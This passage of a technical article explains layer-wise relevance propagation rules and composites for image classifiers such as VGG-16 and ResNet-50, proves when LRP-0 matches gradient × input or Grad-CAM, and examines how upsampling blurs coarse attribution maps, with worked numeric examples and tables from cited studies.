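| LRP-ε, ε = 0.1 | $z_{ij}/(z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j))$ | 5.85 and −1.95 | 25 and −24.5 |
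| LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | $(z_{ij} + \gamma z^+_{ij})/\sum_k (z_{kj} + \gamma z^+_{kj})$ | 5.45 and −1.45 | 4.63 and −3.63 |
| z+ rule | $z^+_{ij}/\sum_k z^+_{kj}$ | 4 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| αβ rule, α = 2, β = −1 | $\alpha z^+_{ij}/\sum_k z^+_{kj} + \beta z^-_{ij}/\sum_k z^-_{kj}$ | 8 and −4 | 2 and −1 |
| αβ rule, α = β = ½ | as above | 2 and 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The last two rows come from the same formula, but the input that contributed −2 gets −4 in one and +2 in the other. The rule permits this, and Bach and colleagues give the example of weighting both halves by ½. They define LRP as a set of constraints rather than a single algorithm, and expect different solutions to satisfy them. Two maps labelled "LRP" can therefore show the same negative evidence in opposite colours, or one can leave it out.

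The notation makes this worse because some later papers subtract the β term instead of adding it and require α − β = 1. Those papers write the table's setting of α = 2 and β = −1 as α = 2 and β = 1.

Rules that favour positive contributions also assume that the relevance they divide is positive, which fails when a class score is negative. Suppose two inputs contribute −6 and 2 to a class score of −4. LRP-0 correctly gives them −6 and 2. The z+ rule gives the whole −4 to the second input, the only one that supported the class. Kohlbrenner and colleagues warn that the αβ rule can reverse the sign of all the relevance in this way, which matters when mapping a class that the network has rejected.

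### The rule for the pixel layer

Unlike activations after a ReLU, pixel values can be negative, so the sign of a pixel's contribution doesn't depend only on the weight. The usual rule for the pixel layer, called the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule, therefore measures each pixel from the end of its possible range. If pixel value $x_i$ must lie between $l_i$ and $h_i$, the rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij} - l_i w^+_{ij} - h_i w^-_{ij}}{\sum_k \left(x_k w_{kj} - l_k w^+_{kj} - h_k w^-_{kj}\right)} R_j$$

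For a positive weight, the numerator is the weight times how far the pixel is above its lowest possible value. For a negative weight, it is the weight's absolute value times how far the pixel is below its highest possible value. If pixels range from −1 to 1, a pixel of 0.2 gives a numerator of 1.2 × 3 = 3.6 for a weight of 3, and 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 for a weight of −3. The numerator is never negative, so any negative relevance at the pixels must have come from higher layers.

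Unlike gradient × input, the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule can give relevance to a pixel of exactly average colour. Montavon's *Tutorial* (2016) applies this rule to handwritten digits, and the resulting maps also highlight some of the empty background. Next to a "3", for example, two red bars mark where extra ink would have made the digit look like an "8".

### Composites

Early applications used one rule for the whole network. LRP-0 works reasonably well this way in shallow networks, but in deep ones its maps are as scattered as those of gradient × input. Samek and colleagues illustrate the cause with consecutive video frames of a weightlifter, across which VGG-16's score for "barbell" changes slowly while the score's gradient changes erratically. The αβ rule gives smoother maps when used throughout, but those maps depend much less on which class is being explained.

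Most people now use a composite, which applies different rules at different depths. In the version Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe as common practice, the fully connected layers use LRP-ε with a small ε, or LRP-0. The convolutional layers use the αβ rule with α = 1 or 2. The first layer uses the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule or a "flat" rule, which divides relevance equally among a neuron's inputs.

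Montavon's tutorial uses a different composite for VGG-16:

| Part of VGG-16 | Rule |
|---|---|
| three fully connected layers | LRP-0 |
| last six convolutional layers | LRP-ε, with ε set to a quarter of the typical size of $z_j$ in the layer |
| second to seventh convolutional layers | LRP-γ, with γ = 0.25 |
| first convolutional layer | $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule |

Both recipes are ordinary composite LRP, but they differ in how they treat negative contributions in the upper convolutional layers. Montavon's recipe passes them on with a negative sign. Kohlbrenner and colleagues' recipe drops them if α = 1. If α = 2, it gives them a total negative relevance equal in size to the neuron's positive relevance.

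The tutorial applies its composite to a photograph of a castle beside a street. VGG-16's "castle" score for the photograph is 11.0. The map highlights the castle's outline in red and marks a traffic sign and part of a roof in blue as evidence against the class.

The choice of rules has some theoretical support. Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, justify the propagation as a "deep Taylor decomposition", which approximates each neuron's relevance by a linear function around a reference point. Different reference points lead to different rules. But the decomposition doesn't determine which rule suits which depth, so the evidence for a particular composite has to come from experiments.

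Kohlbrenner and colleagues ran what they describe as the first quantitative test of composites. They measured the localisation score, the fraction of positive relevance that falls inside the box around the object. They tested VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and CaffeNet, a shallower network, on about 10,000 images from Pascal VOC, a dataset whose photographs often contain several kinds of object. "Small objects" are those whose boxes cover at most a quarter of the image.

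| Rules | ImageNet, small objects | ImageNet, all | Pascal VOC, small objects | Pascal VOC, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 throughout | 0.236 | 0.632 | 0.236 | 0.480 |
| αβ throughout, α = 1 | 0.306 | 0.699 | 0.163 | 0.403 |
| αβ throughout, α = 2 | 0.332 | 0.706 | 0.205 | 0.452 |
| composite, α = 1 | 0.347 | 0.690 | 0.306 | 0.539 |
| composite, α = 2, flat first layer | 0.397 | 0.714 | 0.307 | 0.532 |
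| equal relevance everywhere | 0.128 | 0.547 | 0.100 | 0.322 |

Composites are clearly better for small objects and on Pascal VOC. The paper reports that they consistently outperform the other methods, but over all ImageNet images the gap almost disappears, and three of the four composites tested scored below the αβ rule with α = 2. An ImageNet object often fills most of the picture, so even a poor map puts most of its relevance inside the bounding box.

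Among the single-rule methods, LRP-0 does worst on ImageNet but beats both versions of the αβ rule on Pascal VOC. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute this to VGG-16's greater depth, which makes LRP-0 noisier, and to the αβ rule's tendency to highlight every object in a photograph.

In the paper's test, covering the object with the average colour reduced the class score more than covering the background did, so the assumption that the networks use the object seems fair on average, though not necessarily for every image.

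### Max pooling and batch normalisation

At a 2×2 max pooling step, one option is to give all the relevance to the cell with the largest activation. Bach and colleagues show that this follows from treating the maximum as the limit of a series of generalised averages. Montavon's tutorial instead treats max pooling as average pooling in the backward pass, so each cell gets relevance in proportion to its activation. If the activations are 4, 3, 1 and 0 and the relevance is 8, the first method gives 8, 0, 0 and 0, and the second gives 4, 3, 1 and 0.

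This makes a visible difference at the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. The winner-takes-all method leaves most cells there with no relevance, just as the backward pass leaves most of them with a zero derivative. The averaging method shares a pooling square's relevance among all its active cells, including those that had no effect on the score.

ResNet-50 applies batch normalisation after each convolution. Once training is over, this step multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds another. Because a convolution is a weighted sum, one can merge the two steps into a single convolution with new weights and a new bias without changing the network's outputs.

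Merging the normalisation into the convolution can change the relevance each input receives. Suppose a convolution has contributions of 6 and −2, and the normalisation then multiplies their sum by −1 and adds 5, which gives 1. If a program passes relevance straight through the normalisation and then applies the z+ rule, the first input gets all the relevance. After merging, the contributions are −6 and 2, so the second input gets it all. Two people using the same trained network and the same rule can therefore get different results if their software handles this step differently.

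### Choosing the rules automatically

Software libraries usually include ready-made composites. Zennit, for example, has one called EpsilonPlusFlat, which uses LRP-ε for fully connected layers, the z+ rule for convolutions and the flat rule for the first layer. Researchers also choose settings for particular applications. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses LRP-ε with ε = 1 for the fully connected layer and the αβ rule for the convolutions. New rules continue to appear. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) propose one in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* as a more robust alternative.

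*EVO-LRP* (Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues, 2025) replaces the hand-picked settings with an evolutionary search, which tests a batch of random settings, keeps the better ones and draws the next batch from around them. The search ran for up to 300 rounds of 100 candidates each, using VGG-16 and 64 ImageNet images. It used one type of rule for the whole network but a separate value of α or ε for each layer.

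They optimised three measures. Faithfulness compares the relevance of pixels with the change in the network's output when those pixels are hidden. Sparseness measures how concentrated the map is, and average sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the image changes slightly. Higher scores are better for faithfulness and sparseness, while lower scores are better for sensitivity.

| Method | Faithfulness | Sparseness | Average sensitivity |
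|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0.086 | 0.492 | 1.16 |
| LRP-ε, tuned | 0.058 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| αβ rule, tuned | 1.46 | 0.670 | 0.273 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.355 | 0.245 | 0.415 |

The tuned αβ rule scores far better than LRP-0 on all three measures, but the figures don't fit the paper's own definitions. The paper defines faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which can't be greater than 1, yet reports 1.46. It gives average sensitivity a range of 0 to 1, yet reports 1.16 for LRP-0. Its sparseness formula gives at least 1 for any map that isn't blank, and gives higher values for more spread-out maps, so the reported values must come from a different formula.

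Zhang and colleagues also say that the tuned αβ rule beat every baseline on every measure, but in their own results LIME did better on faithfulness. LIME hides parts of an image and fits a simple model to the network's responses. Its mean faithfulness score was 2.24, although its scores varied widely between images. I would take these numbers as a sign that the settings matter a great deal, but not as a measure of how much better the tuned maps are.

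The search didn't find a composite that consistently beat a single type of rule. This doesn't really contradict Kohlbrenner and colleagues, because the "single" rule still had a different α in each layer. Zhang and colleagues found composites hard to search because there are so many combinations of rules and values. Better composites may therefore exist.

### Stopping at a layer or going on to the pixels

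LRP produces relevance for every layer it passes through, so it can stop at any of them. Summing the relevance across channels at each cell gives a map with the same grid as that layer. Montavon's tutorial shows maps of the castle at four depths of VGG-16, with grids of 7×7, 28×28, 56×56 and 224×224 cells, and the map gets sharper at each step.

The last step is to add up the three colour channels at each pixel, which gives a map with one value per pixel. Unlike a map from the last convolutional layer, it doesn't need to be enlarged to fit over the photograph. *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2016) describes an option in between, which is to stop using the weights at some layer and spread the relevance evenly from there down to the pixels.

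## What algebra shows: when the three methods give the same map

For some networks, two of these methods provably give the same map for every image. LRP with its basic rule, LRP-0, matches gradient × input if the network's only activation function is ReLU. If the network also has an averaging head, as ResNet-50 does, LRP-0 stopped at the last convolutional layer matches Grad-CAM before its final ReLU. Gradient saliency matches neither LRP-0 nor Grad-CAM except in contrived cases.

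### LRP-0 and gradient × input

Let $g_j$ be the derivative of the class score with respect to $a_j$, the activation of neuron $j$. We claim that LRP-0 gives every neuron a relevance of $a_j g_j$.

The claim is true at the score itself, where LRP starts with a relevance equal to the score and the derivative is 1. Now suppose it is true for all the neurons in one layer. Substituting $R_j = a_j g_j$ into the rule gives the relevance of neuron *i* in the layer below:

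$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, a_j g_j$$

If neuron *j*'s ReLU is on, $a_j$ equals $z_j$ and the two cancel. If it is off, $a_j$ is zero and the whole term disappears. This leaves

$$R_i = a_i \sum_{j \text{ on}} w_{ij}\, g_j = a_i g_i$$

because the sum is exactly what the backward pass computes for $g_i$: each derivative from above, times the weight, for the neurons that are on. The claim therefore holds for the layer below too, and so on down to the pixels.

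This is why both methods gave 14 for *a* and −6 for *b* in the small network from the first section.

Ancona et al. credit Shrikumar et al. and Kindermans et al. with proving this in 2016, and give their own proof that also covers other activation functions. LRP-0 multiplies each input by a modified derivative, computed by a backward pass that uses the ratio *f*(*z*)/*z* in place of the slope of the activation function *f* at *z*. For a ReLU, the slope and the ratio are both 1 when *z* is positive and both 0 when it is negative.

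For most other functions, the slope and the ratio differ. The tanh function at *z* = 2 has a slope of 0.07 but a ratio of 0.48. The gap is larger for the sigmoid function near zero, where its value is about 0.5 and dividing by a small *z* gives a huge number. At *z* = 0.01 its slope is 0.25 and its ratio is about 50, and at *z* = −0.01 the ratio is about −50. In Ancona and colleagues' experiments with sigmoid networks, LRP concentrated its relevance on a few features. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) attributes this to LRP being designed only for ReLU and tanh.

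The equality also gives gradient × input a better justification than it originally had. Shrikumar and colleagues proposed the method to make maps sharper, but Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues point out that the original paper gave no strong argument for the improvement. In a ReLU network, dividing the score at every layer in proportion to the contributions gives the same result as gradient × input.

### Conditions that are easy to break

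The cancellation works only if $z_j$ includes the bias. Kohlbrenner and colleagues' version, which leaves the bias out of the denominator, therefore differs from gradient × input.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) omits the bias when deriving the rule. It approximates each neuron with a linear function around a reference input, and divides by the neuron's change from its value at the reference. With a reference of zero, that change is $z_j - b_j$, but the paper writes $z_j$, which is the same only if there is no bias. Dividing by $z_j - b_j$, as the derivation implies, gives the version that conserves relevance and differs from gradient × input.

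By contrast, LRP-0 with the bias included equals gradient × input but doesn't conserve relevance. VGG-16 has a bias for every filter and every fully connected unit, so neither map sums to the class score.

The stabiliser in LRP-ε also stops the cancellation from being complete. Each active neuron on a path from a pixel to the score now multiplies that path's contribution by

$$\frac{z_j}{z_j + \varepsilon}$$

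*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) states that LRP-ε equals gradient × input, but this is exact only when ε is negligible. In Montavon's composite for VGG-16, six layers use LRP-ε with ε set to a quarter of the layer's typical $z_j$. A path through six typical neurons then keeps 0.8⁶, or 26%, of its contribution, while a path through six neurons with a quarter of the typical value keeps 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. LRP-ε with a large ε is therefore gradient × input with the contributions of weakly active paths reduced the most.

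For the equality to hold, max pooling must give all the relevance to the largest cell, as the backward pass does with the derivative. Treating max pooling as average pooling, as Montavon's tutorial does, breaks the equality.

Batch normalisation can also break the equality between gradient × input and LRP-0, unless the software first merges the normalisation into the convolution. In the last section's example, with a derivative of 1 at the output, gradient × input assigns −6 and 2 to the two inputs. LRP-0 assigns them 1.5 and −0.5 if the relevance is passed straight through the normalisation, so both signs are reversed.

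Finally, every layer must use LRP-0, because the often-repeated equivalence between LRP and gradient × input holds only for that rule. Most people now use composites, so most LRP maps at the pixels are not gradient × input maps, even for ReLU networks.

If the network has no biases, a few other methods can also give the same map. Integrated gradients averages the derivatives along a straight line from a reference image to the photograph, then multiplies the averages by the difference between the two images. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every input doubles the score and leaves the derivatives unchanged, so with a reference of zero the average is the derivative at the photograph. DeepLIFT divides up the score's change from a reference. Ancona and colleagues prove that LRP-0 also matches DeepLIFT if that reference is zero, the network has no biases and its activation functions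 are zero at zero.

Outside such cases, these methods can produce different results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats DeepLIFT and integrated gradients as approximations of the same quantity only for restricted architectures. For networks with layers such as attention or group normalisation, it recommends treating them as separate methods.

### LRP-0 and Grad-CAM with an averaging head

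An averaging head computes the score as a weighted sum of the channel means $m_k$, plus a bias. LRP-0 gives each mean a relevance equal to its contribution, $w^c_k m_k$. The pooling step then divides this among the channel's $Z$ cells in proportion to their activations:

$$\frac{A^k_{ij}}{Z\, m_k} \cdot w^c_k m_k = \frac{w^c_k}{Z} A^k_{ij}$$

The mean cancels. Summing over the channels gives the relevance of the cell:

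$$R_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{w^c_k}{Z} A^k_{ij}$$

Grad-CAM's channel weight for this head is also $w^c_k/Z$, so Grad-CAM before its ReLU has exactly the same formula.

Draelos and Carin prove that CAM, Grad-CAM and their own HiResCAM also agree up to a constant factor on networks with this kind of head, and they list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as examples. HiResCAM is gradient × input at the last convolutional layer, so the result for LRP-0 also follows from combining their result with that of Ancona and colleagues.

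A grid of 2×2 cells with two channels is enough to check it by hand:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The class has a weight of 2 for the first channel and −1 for the second, and no bias. The channel means are 1.5 and 1, so the score is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 2.

For Grad-CAM, the derivative is 2/4 = 0.5 in every cell of the first channel and −1/4 = −0.25 in every cell of the second. These are the channel weights. The top right cell gets 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

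LRP-0 starts from the score of 2 and gives the first channel's mean a relevance of 3 and the second's −1. The first channel's activations are 4 and 2, so the 3 splits into 2 for the top left cell and 1 for the top right. The second channel's −1 splits into −0.5 for the top right and −0.5 for the bottom left. The top right cell's total is again 0.5.

| Method | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
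|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM before its ReLU | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| LRP-0 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | 1.82 | 0.55 | −0.36 | 0 |
| z+ rule | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| largest absolute derivative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first four rows each sum to the score of 2. Grad-CAM's final ReLU would then remove the −0.5, leaving the same two cells highlighted as in the z+ map. But the top right cell is a quarter as bright as the top left in the Grad-CAM map and half as bright in the z+ map, because Grad-CAM subtracts the second channel's evidence from that cell before removing negative values, while the z+ rule discards that evidence at the start.

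The last row applies the gradient saliency method to the activations instead of the pixels. The result is flat because the averaging head that makes LRP-0 and Grad-CAM identical also removes all spatial information from the derivatives at that layer.

In ResNet-50, LRP matches Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer under many more rules than LRP-0 alone. To reach this layer, relevance passes through only one linear layer and one pooling step. The common composites use LRP-0 or LRP-ε for the linear layer. With LRP-ε, the only denominator is that of the class score, so ε shrinks the whole map by a single factor. The pooling step gives the same shares under LRP-0, LRP-γ and the z+ rule, because the activations after a ReLU are never negative. The convolution rules have no effect here because relevance has not yet passed through a convolution. Quite different composites therefore give the same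 map at this layer, up to a scale factor, and it matches the Grad-CAM map except in the negative cells.

Below this layer, LRP continues to divide each cell's relevance among the neurons beneath it, while Grad-CAM does no further weighting. Running Grad-CAM at an earlier layer doesn't restore the match, because the derivatives there vary from cell to cell.

### A flattening head

If the network flattens its grid, each cell has its own weight. Take a single channel whose activations and cell weights for the class are

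$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top left cell contributes 6 to the score and the bottom right contributes −2, so the score is 4. LRP-0 recovers these contributions exactly. Grad-CAM averages the four weights to get 0.5 and multiplies the whole channel by it:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

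The Grad-CAM map $L$ shows both cells at full brightness, although setting the bottom right activation to zero would raise the score from 4 to 6. The final ReLU can't correct this because the averaging has already made the value positive.

This is the simplest version of the problem that Draelos and Carin describe for networks with one fully connected layer after the grid. In general, with $g^k_{ij}$ for the derivative at a cell and $\bar g^k$ for its average over the channel, LRP-0 and Grad-CAM before its ReLU differ at each cell by

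$$\sum_k \left(g^k_{ij} - \bar g^k\right) A^k_{ij}$$

A derivative that varies across the grid matters only where the channel is active. Differences in separate channels can also cancel out, so the maps may look alike even when their weights differ.

The treatment of max pooling also matters here. The last section's pooling square had activations of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and a relevance of 8, so the derivative at the pooled value is 2. The backward pass then gives the four cells derivatives of 2, 0, 0 and 0.

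| Method | Values for the four cells |
|---|---|
| LRP-0, largest cell takes all | 8, 0, 0, 0 |
| LRP-0, max pooling treated as average pooling | 4, 3, 1, 0 |
| Grad-CAM, if this square were the whole channel | 2, 1.5, 0.5, 0 |

When LRP treats max pooling as average pooling, its map has the same pattern within the square as the Grad-CAM map, with values twice as large. Both patterns come from the activations. A real channel in VGG-16 has 49 such squares, and LRP can still give each one a different total, or even a different sign, while Grad-CAM multiplies the activations in all of them by the same number. But part of the resemblance between an LRP map and a Grad-CAM map for VGG-16 could come from how the software handles max pooling.

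### What the trained weights decide

We can't work out how large the difference between LRP-0 and Grad-CAM is in a trained VGG-16 from the formula for that difference alone. The size depends on how much the derivatives vary over the grid and whether they vary where the channels are active. Training determines both, so we have to measure them on real images.

Two identical maps can also both be wrong. In the small network with *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, both LRP-0 and gradient × input assign 14 to *a*, but setting *a* to 0 lowers the score by only 5, from 8 to 3. The first hidden unit switches off as *a* decreases, and neither method accounts for this because both use only the ReLUs that are on for the original input. The value of −6 assigned to *b* happens to be right, since setting *b* to 0 raises the score from 8 to 14.

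An averaging head avoids this problem at the last convolutional layer. Everything above that layer is linear, so removing a cell's activations lowers the score by exactly the cell's value in the map. Draelos and Carin's guarantee for a single fully connected layer also relies on this linearity, and it applies to cells rather than pixels. They know of no gradient-based method with such a guarantee for every architecture.

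Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, suggest another reason not to read too much into similar maps. An image classifier detects all the important features in a picture, whichever class is being explained, and largely separates the classes only in its final linear layer, so they find it unsurprising that maps for different classes look alike. To test whether a map highlights the right objects, they use artificial scenes in which they know which objects matter.

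### Where gradient saliency fits

Gradient saliency can match the absolute value of a gradient × input map if all input values have the same absolute value. For example, in a black-and-white drawing with ink stored as 1 and paper as −1, multiplying a derivative by the input can change only its sign, which gradient saliency removes. In a ReLU network, the gradient saliency map of this drawing is therefore the LRP-0 map without its signs.

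Photographs don't have this property, since their pixel values vary in size. But gradient saliency, gradient × input and LRP-0 all use the same ReLU pattern and the same derivatives, so their maps can still share some scattered texture.

The table below compares the methods when LRP and the gradient methods propagate back to the input pixels and Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer.

| Method | What gets its own weight | How it uses activations | Evidence against the class | Does the map sum to the class score? |
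|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | each colour value of each pixel | only to determine which ReLUs are on and which cells win at pooling | loses its sign | no |
| Gradient × input | each colour value of each pixel | as for gradient saliency, then multiplies by the pixel value | stays negative | in ReLU networks without biases |
| Grad-CAM | each channel | multiplies them by the channel weight | cancels against positive evidence in the same cell, then the ReLU removes what is left below zero | with an averaging head, before the ReLU and apart from the bias |
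| LRP-0 | each connection between neurons | to calculate shares at every layer | stays negative | apart from biases |
| LRP-ε | each connection between neurons | to calculate shares at every layer | stays negative but shrinks along with the positive evidence | no, because ε absorbs some |
| LRP-γ | each connection between neurons | to calculate shares at every layer | stays negative but counts for less | apart from biases |
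| z+ rule | each connection between neurons | to calculate shares at every layer | disappears at each neuron | apart from biases |

### Why some LRP maps are less noisy

Gradients and LRP can both be written as a product of matrices, one per layer. The matrices contain the derivatives of each layer's outputs with respect to its inputs for gradients, and the shares for LRP. In *Playing the network backward*, Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues (2026) describe gradients and the whole αβ family as outcomes of a two-player game on the network under different equilibria.

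*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) uses the matrices to calculate how large the values in a map can get. Under the z+ rule, the shares at every neuron lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. If the starting relevance is 1, the map's total therefore stays between 0 and 1 at every layer, whatever the weights. LRP-0 has no such limit, because its denominators can be close to zero. For gradients, the limit is the product of the norms of all the layers' weight matrices, which can become very large in a deep network.

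The result is less impressive for the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = −1. The limit is still independent of the weights, but for a network of *n* layers it is

$$3 \cdot 4^{\,n-1}$$

which comes to about 3.2 billion for 16 layers. This is below the paper's limit for gradients only if the layers' weight matrices have an average size above roughly 3.8. For LRP-γ, the proof requires γ to be greater than 1 and large enough to keep the negative contributions in check, so it doesn't cover the value of 0.25 in Montavon's composite.

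Binder and colleagues also measured how much maps vary in practice. For each of the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images, they made two sets of copies with added noise or altered colours, averaged the maps within each set, and compared the two averages. A stable method should give similar averages. The table gives their ratios for ResNet-50 with 25 noisy copies per set, where a number above 1 means that the gradient-based averages were further apart.

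| Comparison | Original maps | Maps rescaled to the same overall size |
|---|---|---|
| squared gradient against z+ rule | 447 | 2.2 |
| squared gradient against αβ rule, α = 2 | 69 | 1.0 |
| gradient × input against z+ rule | 337 | 5.4 |
| gradient × input against αβ rule, α = 2 | 52 | 2.4 |

The huge ratios for the original maps mostly reflect differences in scale, which aren't visible in a picture. The rescaled maps allow a fairer comparison, and on them the z+ rule still has a clear advantage. The αβ rule with α = 2 does no better than the squared gradient with 25 copies, though it does slightly better with 100.

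ResNet-50 is a ReLU network, so the gradient × input rows also apply to LRP-0. The greater stability therefore comes from favouring positive contributions, not from passing relevance back layer by layer. For Swin-V2-Tiny, a transformer, the rescaled LRP-γ maps instead varied more than both kinds of gradient map, with ratios between 0.2 and 0.8.

Binder and colleagues don't claim that any of the methods is better overall. They think the independence from the weights explains why LRP maps change relatively little when researchers replace the weights in a network's upper layers with random numbers. This stability is hardly evidence that the maps are faithful, since a picture that ignored the network altogether would be perfectly stable.

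The supplement to the 2026 version of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* reports faithfulness for three networks, again with 1,000 ImageNet images. Faithfulness fell when the αβ rule gave too much weight to negative contributions, and when γ was too low. For Swin-V2-Tiny, even a γ of 10 was too low. An appropriate value was 1,000, or 4,000 times the value Montavon's tutorial uses for part of VGG-16.

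## What upsampling does to a coarse map

For ResNet-50, Grad-CAM computes 49 values, but the finished map has 50,176, one for each pixel of a 224×224 image. Upsampling fills in the rest by interpolation. *CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) puts the interpolated share at 99.9%. Upsampling doesn't involve the network, and it gives every coarse map the same soft look, whichever method produced it.

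Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues point out that upsampling gives CAM and Grad-CAM maps connected zones, which are easier to read than the scattered dots of a gradient map. Upsampling also blurs the map, and the blur gets worse as the grid gets smaller.

### Bilinear interpolation

The usual method of enlargement is bilinear interpolation, which is easiest to follow in one dimension. Take a map with two cells, 2 and 0, and enlarge it fourfold to eight pixels. Each cell covers four pixels, and its value belongs at the centre of those four, so the two centres are four pixels apart. A pixel between the centres gets a weighted average of both cells, with more weight for the nearer one. The third pixel is half a pixel from the left centre and three and a half from the right, so its value is 7/8 × 2 + 1/8 × 0 = 1.75. Pixels beyond the outermost centres copy the nearest cell. The eight pixels are

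$$2,\quad 2,\quad 1.75,\quad 1.25,\quad 0.75,\quad 0.25,\quad 0,\quad 0$$

In two dimensions, the same thing happens along the rows and then along the columns, so each pixel is a weighted average of at most four cells. In ResNet-50, a cell covers 32×32 pixels. Two neighbouring pixels in a row can therefore differ by at most 1/32 of the largest difference between neighbouring cells, which rules out sharp edges. A bright spot is always brightest around the centre of a cell, so every enlarged map has the same 49 possible locations for bright spots.

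Other interpolation methods produce different maps. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest cell and would give 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0. Bicubic interpolation fits curves through more distant cells and can produce slightly negative pixels beside a bright cell, even if no cell is negative. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) object that the choice of method affects the map although it has no connection to the values the network computed.

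### Where the detail disappears

Suppose a pixel-level map has all its importance in one place:

$$8,\quad 0,\quad 0,\quad 0,\quad 0,\quad 0,\quad 0,\quad 0$$

Averaging each group of four pixels gives two cells with values 2 and 0, and enlarging them gives the same eight numbers as before, from 2 down to 0. The second pixel, which had no importance, is now as bright as the first.

A map with its 8 at the fourth pixel instead of the first would also produce these eight numbers. The two original maps have a correlation of −0.14 because they highlight different pixels. After averaging and enlarging, their correlation is 1. The averaging causes this, since it gives both maps the same cell values before they are enlarged.

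Enlargement can't make different maps identical. Cells of 0 and 2 become 0, 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1.25, 1.75, 2, 2, which is the mirror image of the first example, and the correlation between the two maps is −1 both before and after enlargement. The difference between two enlarged maps is the enlarged difference between their cells, so it is zero everywhere only if the cells are equal. But two maps with different cells still have blobs of the same size and equally soft edges, and at a glance a reader can easily mistake this shared texture for agreement about what mattered in the image.

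### Correlations between enlarged maps

Researchers often compare maps by correlating their pixels. Two enlarged ResNet-50 maps have 50,176 pairs of pixels, but those pixels contain no more information than the original 49 pairs of cells.

For 50,176 independent pairs of unrelated values, a correlation beyond ±0.009 would occur by chance only about 5% of the time, whereas for 49 pairs the threshold is about ±0.28. A correlation of 0.2 between two enlarged maps would therefore look highly significant in a test that counts pixels, although unrelated cells would often produce it. Enlargement makes the sample look about a thousand times larger than it is, but it doesn't systematically raise the correlation.

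The 49 cells of the coarse map are not independent, because neighbouring cells have overlapping receptive fields and so tend to have similar values. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. In a test that Jalwana and colleagues ran on photographs from Pascal VOC, always pointing at the centre of the image hit the object 69.6% of the time. If two methods both give maps that are brighter in the middle, their maps will therefore tend to correlate positively even if they have nothing else in common. It is safer to calculate the correlation on the cells and compare it with the correlation between maps of different photographs.

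### Relevance on a coarse grid

If LRP stops at the last convolutional layer and software enlarges the result, its last step is the same as Grad-CAM's. For ResNet-50 under the common composites, the cell values in the two maps also match, apart from scale and the negative cells, as derived earlier. For VGG-16 the values can differ, but both maps have 14×14 cells and look equally blurry once enlarged.

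LRP can also produce a soft map without upsampling. Below a chosen layer, the flat redistribution that Bach and colleagues proposed in 2016 divides each neuron's relevance equally among its inputs. In one dimension, with filters three inputs wide, a relevance of 9 becomes 3, 3, 3 one layer down and 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 two layers down. The relevance forms a hill that widens with every layer until it covers the neuron's whole receptive field.

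In ResNet-50, bilinear interpolation spreads a single bright cell into a patch 64 pixels wide that fades toward its edges. Flat redistribution from the last convolutional layer would produce a similar but much wider patch, and so an even softer map, because the receptive field is 483 pixels wide.

Bach and colleagues consider a coarse map a guide to the region a classifier relies on, and a fine map a guide to the local cues within it. They compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises many small patches of the image. For a photograph of a chair, the fine map showed that the older classifier mostly used the structure of the chair itself, which was hard to see in the coarse map. They suggest using both in medicine, with a coarse map to find suspicious tissue and a fine one to check the decision.

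### Relevance as a channel weight

Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *Relevance-CAM*, use LRP only to weight the channels. They pass relevance back to a chosen layer, add up the relevance of all the cells in each channel, and multiply the feature map by the total:

$$L_{ij} = \sum_k \Big(\sum_{p,q} R^k_{pq}\Big) A^k_{ij}$$

Here $R^k_{pq}$ is the relevance of one cell of channel $k$. The sum discards where the relevance was, so the spatial detail comes entirely from the feature maps, as in Grad-CAM. The resulting map needs the same upsampling.

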